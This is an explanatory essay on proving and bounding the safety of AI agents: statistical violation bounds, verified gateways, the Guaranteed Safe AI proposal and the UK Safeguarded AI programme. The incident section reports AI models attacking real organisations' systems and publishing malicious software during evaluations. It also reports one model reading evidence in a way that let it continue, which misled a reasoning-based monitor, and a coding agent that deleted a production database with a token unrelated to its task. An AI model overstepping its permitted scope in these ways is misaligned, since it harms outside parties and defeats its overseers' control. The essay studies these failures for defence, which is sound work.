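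More runs can't make up for a poor choice of states. Suppose the robot returns to the kitchen promptly on most days but usually stays away when someone has asked it to fetch a parcel. If no condition records the request, both situations are the same state, and the chain assigns them one average probability of a prompt return, which is too low for ordinary days and too high when there is a parcel. The future then depends on something outside the present state, which violates the Markov assumption, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting error.

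### What 1,000 clean runs show

A simpler approach is to run the agent many times and count violations, without modelling its states at all. Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without breaking a rule. If r is the chance of a violation in each run, the chance of this clean record is (1 − r)^1000. The largest r for which that chance is still at least 5 percent is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

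If an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without a violation, the 95 percent upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.3 percent per run. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.997^1000) of containing at least one violation, so a clean test record does not rule out a high chance of failure in the next batch of the same size.

The true rate may be far lower. This calculation is the zero-violation case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a probability from a count. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of the interval is zero when the sample contains no harmful outputs.

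If the shop handles 10,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.3 percent means 30 violations a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the shop would need about three million runs without a violation, which is 300 days of its entire traffic, and it would probably have replaced the model before then.

In ActGov's results on AgentDyn, two of the 280 test attacks (0.7 percent) succeeded. The same method would give an upper bound of about 2.2 percent on the success rate if those attacks were independent draws from the attacks that the agent will face. They aren't, because the benchmark combines a small number of tasks with a small number of injected instructions.

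The interval is valid only if the runs are independent. If the refund agent's 1,000 runs were 20 requests repeated 50 times each, and the agent always behaved the same way on the same request, the shop would have only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 14 percent. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which uses the interval to bound the share of attacks that a guard misses, states that the test cases must be independent samples from one fixed distribution.

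Several ordinary events break that assumption:

- **A model update.** The 1,000 runs were samples of the old model's behaviour. The new model may be better, but the old count doesn't limit its violation rate, and the shop has to start again from zero. A changed prompt or a new tool has the same effect.
- **A new mix of tasks.** Suppose the agent breaks a rule in one in ten gift card refunds and never otherwise. If gift cards make up one request in 1,000 during testing, the overall rate is 0.01 percent, and a clean record is about 90 percent likely. After Christmas, gift cards might make up a fifth of all requests, and the rate would rise to 2 percent.
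- **Hostile input.** If one wording in a million makes the agent pay out every time, tests on ordinary messages will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can send it in every message, and for those runs the violation rate is 100 percent.

None of these events weakens a verified refund limit, as long as every payment still passes through the gateway.

### Bounds on a model's outputs

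A program can calculate limits on how likely a language model is to propose a forbidden call, given a fixed prompt and a short answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by reading the model's probabilities for each next token. Nobody can prove that a language model will never propose a forbidden call.

The program builds a tree of possible answers and always extends the most probable unfinished one. A fixed test decides whether each complete answer is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.90, the unacceptable ones 0.02, and the unfinished ones 0.08. The chance of an unacceptable answer is then at least 2 percent, and at most 10 percent if all the unfinished answers prove unacceptable. These limits have no sampling error and get tighter as the tree grows.

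Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models with answers limited to 16 or 32 tokens. The longer answers took about two minutes per prompt. They then applied the method to randomly sampled adversarial prompts that tried to extract email addresses from a leaked collection. They found with 95 percent confidence that, for at least 42 percent of such prompts, each model had more than a 10 percent chance of revealing an address.

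A short tool call could fit within 32 tokens, so the method could in principle bound the chance that an agent's first call is a 900-dollar refund. Extending this to a whole run is much harder, because each later prompt contains the result of the previous call, and the number of possible continuations grows quickly. The bounds hold only for the same weights, prompt and sampling method. Computing them also requires the model's token probabilities, which users of a commercial service may not have.

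According to Moon and Varshney, C³LLM gives Clopper–Pearson intervals for the risk in multi-turn conversations and finds failures that single-turn tests miss. Those intervals depend on the distribution of conversations in the sample, just as the refund agent's bound depends on its test requests.

### Why a model learned from logs leaves things out

Suppose the shop wants a proof and builds an action model from every kind of call logged in 1,000 runs. A kind of call that the agent makes in one run in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of being absent from the log. If there are 100 such kinds, the log will probably miss about 37. The model is then an under-approximation, and a proof about it does not cover the missing kinds of call.

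ProbGuard partly corrects for missing data in its household models by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that an expert considers possible, so a transition that never occurred still gets a small probability. This covers unseen transitions between known states, but not a tool that nobody thought to describe. Wang and colleagues had to drop the correction from the driving models because it would have required too many runs, so any transition missing from those logs has a probability of zero.

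The shop can repair the safety claim by making the gateway refuse everything outside the model. If all effects pass through the gateway, every trace the system can now produce is in the model, so a proof about the model also holds for the system. The shop still needs that proof, because the logs may include calls that break the policy. The model also has to include the arguments of each call, because a model that lists only "refund" would allow refunds of any size.

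Sistla and colleagues do something similar with the parts of Linux that Tether can't track. Some programs exchange data through shared memory, and the usual system calls don't reveal the exchange, so Tether blocks shared memory. A stricter version of its policy also blocks background processes and databases, so it raises a false alarm on every harmless run that needs one.

The log provides an estimate of the loss of usefulness. The share of future calls that will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of recorded calls. If 1,000 recorded calls include 20 kinds that appear once, the gateway will refuse about 2 percent of future calls for being unfamiliar. If a task takes 30 calls and the refusals are independent, about 45 percent of tasks (1 − 0.98^30) will have at least one call refused for this reason.

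The loss is much larger on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60 percent under rules developed for AgentDyn. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5 to 22.4 percent. Of the 19 rules they published, 11 are active for only one of the two benchmarks.

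The shop can recover some of this usefulness by reviewing refused calls and adding the legitimate ones to the model, but the solver then has to check the rules again, as with Greenlight's updates.

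## Incidents in which assumptions about boundaries and permissions failed

The following incidents are evidence about the assumptions that proofs rely on. They don't show that any proof was wrong, because nobody had formally proved anything about the systems involved. In Anthropic's security tests, a network that was supposed to be sealed was open to the internet. At a small software company, a coding agent had access to a token (a digital key) that allowed it to delete the live database.

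### A sealed exercise with an open connection

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model looks for secret text on another machine in a fictional company's network. The model runs without the usual filters against hacking because they would hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this is safe only if the exercise is properly contained.

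*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the open internet. In seven runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

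With an action model that contains no connection to the outside, it would have been easy to prove that no sequence of actions could affect an outside machine, whichever language model chose them. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have applied to any of the seven runs, because the exercise's real network allowed connections that the action model left out. This made complete mediation, the assumption that every effect passes through the checked boundary, false before Claude took its first action.

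Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation for a similar incident involving OpenAI and Irregular. An unnamed source said that the sandboxes had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, an engineer at Irregular could have found the connection open and seen nothing wrong. A test of the network is useful only if both companies have agreed in writing on what the network should allow.

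### How Anthropic found the error

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It was able to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

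The first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so the false assumption had persisted for about six months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar severity.

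A short program could have exposed the error much earlier by trying to contact an outside server from inside the sandbox before each exercise. The exercise would start only if the attempt failed. This test works regardless of how the language model behaves. Anthropic says that checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Waiting for visible harm is much slower, since only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review led to a break-in.

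The test, like Anderson's tiger teams, can reveal an opening but can't prove that none exists. An analysis of the network's configuration can cover every route the configuration describes, but it can't show whether the running machines match that configuration. The two checks work best together. Neither would necessarily have caught the problem OpenAI disclosed, because its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an environment that was meant to be sealed and appeared to be.

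### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones too. They have since resumed under new rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model being tested, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
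- Before a partner starts testing, the model analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision.
- The partner confirms that the exercise can be solved, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another one.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens, and ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so there would have been time to step in.

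Some evaluations may still need internet access. For those, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

Prompts must now also specify which systems are in scope, which the prompts in the four incidents did not, and state limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and this is false, the model can conclude that everything it reaches must belong to the exercise. "You should not access the internet" is still a usable rule if the network is misconfigured, although nothing forces the model to follow it.

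### Why the models' own judgement was not enough

In July, Anthropic thought that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the situation looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in a way that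 allowed it to continue.

False beliefs are a problem for any guarantee that refers to what an agent believes. Dennis and colleagues proved that their cruise control accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. If its written reasoning counted as its beliefs, Mythos 5 would have satisfied a similar rule, "attack only what you believe is simulated", while publishing real malicious software.

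One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, had the same weakness. A test showed that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. New monitors that can block an action during a run reliably caught the behaviour. A check of the network connection doesn't depend on the model's account.

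Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Newer models take harmful actions less often, but they still need the boundary. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. If these rates applied to independent runs on a real open network, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 96 percent after two runs of Mythos 5 and 97 percent after ten runs of a newer model. The real rates may be quite different, since Anthropic is unsure how far results from a simulation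 carry over. But evaluators run such exercises thousands of times, so even a much lower rate could lead to harmful actions.

### Internet access that the testers intended

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it access. A connection test would only have confirmed that the model had this access. The testers made a wrong assumption about how the model would use a permission that covered far more than the exercise needed.

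Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data or got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch user forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose in tasks unrelated to hacking, such as searching the web and filling in forms.

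Anthropic responded in October by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA hasta poder garantizar el* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

Suspending live web access during evaluations replaces a difficult policy with a simple one. A program can test whether "No connection leaves the sandbox" holds, whereas "Use the web but do nothing harmful" would need a rule for every form on every website. However, evaluations without live access provide less evidence of how an agent behaves on the real web. The suspension also doesn't work for everyday use, where an agent often needs the web to do its job. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the test prompts might have prevented some of the failures, but because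 unclear tasks come up every day in real use, it also relies on training and on classifiers that block dangerous actions.

### A deletion that the permissions allowed

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent had been working in staging, a copy of the system where developers can try changes safely, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. It made the call with a token from a file unrelated to its task.

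PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company had given the agent explicit safety rules. Those rules were a written policy, and nothing at the system boundary enforced them. What Railway's servers did enforce was the permissions of the token. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side: the token was valid, and the servers carried out the request as they would have done for any other program. The token had the broadest scope that Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Written in Cedar for illustration, its permissions would look roughly like this:

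```
permit (
  principal == Token::"cli",
  action,
  resource in Account::"PocketOS"
);
```

The line `action` has no condition, so Cedar would have allowed the deletion unless a separate forbid policy blocked it. Even if Railway had proved that its servers execute only requests that the token permits, the same deletion could have happened without contradicting the proof, because the token permitted it.

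The failed assumption was that the token allowed only what its owner needed it for. Crane says PocketOS had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. A solver query over the permissions would have shown this. Write C(r) for "the token permits request r" and D(r) for "r deletes production data". The query asks whether any request satisfies

C(r) ∧ D(r),

and the solver would have returned a deletion like the one on 24 April.

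A narrower token might not have been enough. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, the last of which can also be limited to a single environment. A token for staging alone would have stopped this deletion. But these scopes limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained permissions only for a separate login method meant for outside applications. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, even the narrowest one might have been able to delete production data. The solver would detect this too, because its query checks whether the deletion is possible, whatever the scope is called.

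### What the query has to include

The query is useful only if it covers the right token. Someone checking the agent's intended permissions would have looked at its staging credentials, found no way to delete production data and declared the agent safe. The action model has to include every credential the agent can read, whether or not anyone meant the agent to use it. PocketOS would have had to search the agent's files for tokens before checking any of them with a solver.

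The description of each operation also has to be complete. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane said that the same call wiped the backups, which were on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the call made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. In either account, describing the call only as "removes one volume" omits its effect on the backups. That effect mattered to the customer, who rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails until Railway restored the data.

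Railway's own safeguards depended on how a volume was deleted. A person who deleted one in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Comparing the two routes would have exposed the difference, much as Cedar's analysis compares two versions of a policy. Railway (2026) has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, and Abdelwahab says it now applies to the backups as well. The token can still delete too much, but the customer has time to notice, which protects the data as long as the same token can't also end the delay early.

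Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which has a fixed list of operations, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This claim is too strong, because a fixed list only limits an agent that has no other access. In April the agent bypassed Railway's existing safeguards by calling the programming interface directly, and an agent using the new connection could do the same if an old token were on the same disk.

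### Why one check cannot replace the other

A wrong boundary makes a proof apply to a system that doesn't exist. With a wrong permission, the proof can apply perfectly and still allow the damage. The two checks therefore give quite different results in the three main cases:

| Case | Test of the deployed network | Query over the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercises with Irregular | Finds a connection that shouldn't exist | Finds nothing, if it analyses the configuration that Anthropic believed was in place |
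| The UK test of Mythos 5 | Finds the connection that the testers intended | Finds that the model may contact systems outside the exercise |
| PocketOS | Finds that the agent can reach Railway, which its work probably required | Finds that the token can delete production data |

The repairs differ in the same way. Anthropic could have kept its rule against internet access and fixed the network, but PocketOS would have needed a different rule even if its software had been flawless at every step.

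## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and proof against a model of the world

A useful query over PocketOS's permissions would have needed a description of what a deletion does to the backups. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such descriptions to everything an AI system could cause that matters for safety, including effects on machines, ecosystems and people. Of the guarantees that researchers have proposed for AI agents, this one has the widest scope. It has three parts:

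- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI can remain a black box. Its outputs take effect only after the verifier has approved them, so the verifier acts as a gateway, but it checks the consequences of a call as well as the call itself. "Safety" here covers any important requirement on behaviour, including some that Alpern and Schneider would class as liveness.

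The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate these effects. This is the condition R ⊆ M from the refund example, except that the traces now contain events in the world as well as tool calls. The words "if feasible" leave room for under-approximations.

### A harm that no single order reveals

Suppose an agent buys cleaning supplies for a group of schools. Its gateway permits any order of less than 20 litres from a list of approved products. The agent orders bleach for one school on Monday and an ammonia-based cleaner for the same school on Thursday. The gateway allows both orders, but the two products release a toxic gas if someone mixes them.

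A rule over sequences of calls could forbid the second order, if somebody had thought of that pair. It would still miss the danger if the caretaker had bought the ammonia cleaner last year, because the agent's own record would then contain only an order for bleach. A world model can include what is in the storeroom, whoever put it there. The check would go like this:

1. The agent proposes an order of bleach.
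2. The model adds the bleach to the storeroom's contents, which already include the ammonia cleaner.
3. The model doesn't try to predict what the staff will do. It allows them to mix any products in the room.
4. One of those mixtures produces the gas. The specification says that nobody may be exposed to it, so the verifier rejects the order.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe proof against a world model as verifying the relation between inputs and outcomes. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, as the proof about PocketFlow's loop does. With one, a single specification covers all 19,900 pairs of 200 products, provided the model includes which products react with each other.

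The model must also describe the storeroom correctly, and it will rule out some harmless orders, such as those from a school that keeps both products safely in separate locked cupboards. The engineers can allow these orders by adding the cupboards to the model, but the guarantee then depends on the staff locking them.

### Levels for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For the world model there are six levels:

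| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, possibly machine-generated, that experts have fully audited |
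| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The top level has no world model. PocketFlow's guarantee comes close to that level because it holds regardless of what the approved tools do to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a real system to mix levels, with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

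The safety specification has eight levels:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise certain human concepts in the world |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI composes from parts, all of which people have audited |
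| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in all contexts |

The shop's refund limit is at level 3. Higher levels involve words such as "harm", which has disputed cases and depends on facts far outside the system. A measurable substitute can fail once an AI optimises for it. If the schools' specification limited the number of reported accidents, for example, an agent could satisfy it by making accidents harder to report.

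The verifier has eleven levels:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that adapts to the system's responses |
| 5 | A similar search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
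| 7 | A combination of levels 5 and 6, which can examine the most worrying areas first |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require at least level 8. The Dafny and Lean proofs in earlier examples are at level 9, as are BEAVER's bounds on a model's short answers. But a level 9 proof holds only relative to the world model. If the world model is a black-box simulator, at level 1, the proof establishes how the AI behaves in the simulator, and nobody knows how closely the simulator matches the world.

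### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

A year earlier, two of the paper's co-authors had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), calling proof "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard for computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the chip's rules. This extends proof-carrying code from software to the hardware that runs it.

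They apply the idea to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software would produce only designs with a proof of safety. Data centres would run only certified programs. DNA synthesis machines and the drones meant to release the virus would need a proof before operating. The attack would have to get past all of these checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover useful algorithms and further tools to turn them into ordinary code with proofs. The deployed programs would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. In a toy example from Tegmark's later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, a network learned to add numbers, an automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and a Dafny proof showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has done anything similar for an entire large language model.

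Their central argument is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". That is true, but a proof only establishes what is impossible in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. The 2024 proposal is also more cautious in other ways, since it accepts bounds on probabilities, allows neural networks to stay in use and leaves open other routes to a guarantee.

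### Objections from physics and biology

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names two critiques as the most substantive. One is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Its basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no such system precisely describes a machine operating in the physical world.

Dickson cites the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as one example. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the design of the landing computer. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

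Biology is much harder to model. The 2024 proposal includes an AI that checks whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Dickson argues that a precise prediction for a new virus would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

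Even with perfect laws of biology, a modeller would also need to know the initial conditions, meaning the state of the body at the start. Dickson cites a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of one whole brain at one moment would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesis machine must also check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A user cannot make this check for a chatbot on a distant server. Dickson therefore doubts the proposal's claim that rival companies or countries could rely on such proofs with little trust in each other.

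The other critique, Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the biological knowledge that such a verifier would need to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because scientists can't yet identify much of the RNA found in humans. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Developers who built only verified tools would lose out to competitors who built generally capable AI.

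Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and the proofs about Signal's compiled code suggest that they were right. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs. The dispute is over whether AI can also supply accurate models of bodies and societies, and progress in proving theorems is little evidence that it can.

### Conservative models and narrow domains

Dickson's demand for a complete simulation is too strict for many systems, because a safety proof needs only a model that allows everything the real system can do. Suppose a neural network controls the pump for a water tank 10 metres deep. The pump can raise the level by at most half a metre per minute, and customers can only lower it. A simple program reads the level once a minute and keeps the pump off whenever it is above 9.5 metres. Write h for the level:

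- If h ≤ 9.5, the level a minute later is at most 9.5 + 0.5 = 10.
- If 9.5 < h ≤ 10, the pump stays off and the level can't rise.

The tank therefore never overflows if it starts at or below 10 metres. The proof doesn't predict how much water people will use or what the network will choose. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people this way, as a set of possible behaviours that the verifier must cover in full.

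The proof assumes that the gauge and the switch work and that no other water enters the tank. Heavy rain could make the last assumption false. Because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, the proposal includes a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over safely. For instance, if the level rises while the pump is off, the backup could open a drain. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which is a fair objection if "guaranteed safe" is taken to mean unconditionally safe.

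Conservative models work less well when they have to represent people who read what an AI writes. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, every message could lead to disaster and the verifier has to reject them all. The verifier can approve a message only if the model rules out some reactions, such as an engineer switching off an alarm because a certain email persuaded them to. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Nobody has yet shown how to build one that is also precise enough to be useful.

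A further reply to Dickson is to include the model's own uncertainty in the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before, then a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Garman's calculation about long tasks used the same formula. To reach 99 percent over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000, and establishing that by observation alone would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error. Such a bound is plausible for a pump, but much less so for an economy or a conflict with an intelligent opponent.

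Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan it might approve. The attacker's knowledge could also be stored in a neural network in a form nobody can audit.

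Their most convincing reply is that some useful guarantees don't need an ambitious model. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means the sequences on a fixed list, engineers can prove, without simulating a human body, that the control software rejects them, though they would still have to secure the hardware. Dickson's biological objection applies to the broader claim that the machine can't make anything harmful, including an unlisted virus.

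### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, one of the 2024 paper's two lead authors, was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The aim was to provide quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

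In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to work on such guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Seven months later ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway.

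Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann writes that the £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof. According to the thesis, timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Ammann adds that AI progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't check an AI that someone downloads and runs without it.

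ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity, but it allowed the existing projects to run to their planned end. The team on one of these, about drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. The team is still working with companies to build and test AI systems, so its work so far is preparation for a guarantee.

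The theoretical work is also unfinished. It is meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In August 2026, 15 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA listed were still active. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. But one of the open problems Ammann identifies is how to show an outsider that a proof is about the system in question and not another one, which is Dickson's objection about the machine in the room.

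Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start, because software has an exact description and engineers have succeeded there before. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds also see value in verified software, so ARIA's new aims are much less controversial than its old ones.

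By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In a further call for proposals, ARIA asks for components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties and a clear statement of the threats and assumptions behind them. It plans to have a separate team attack each verified component, which could expose assumptions that are false in the running system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
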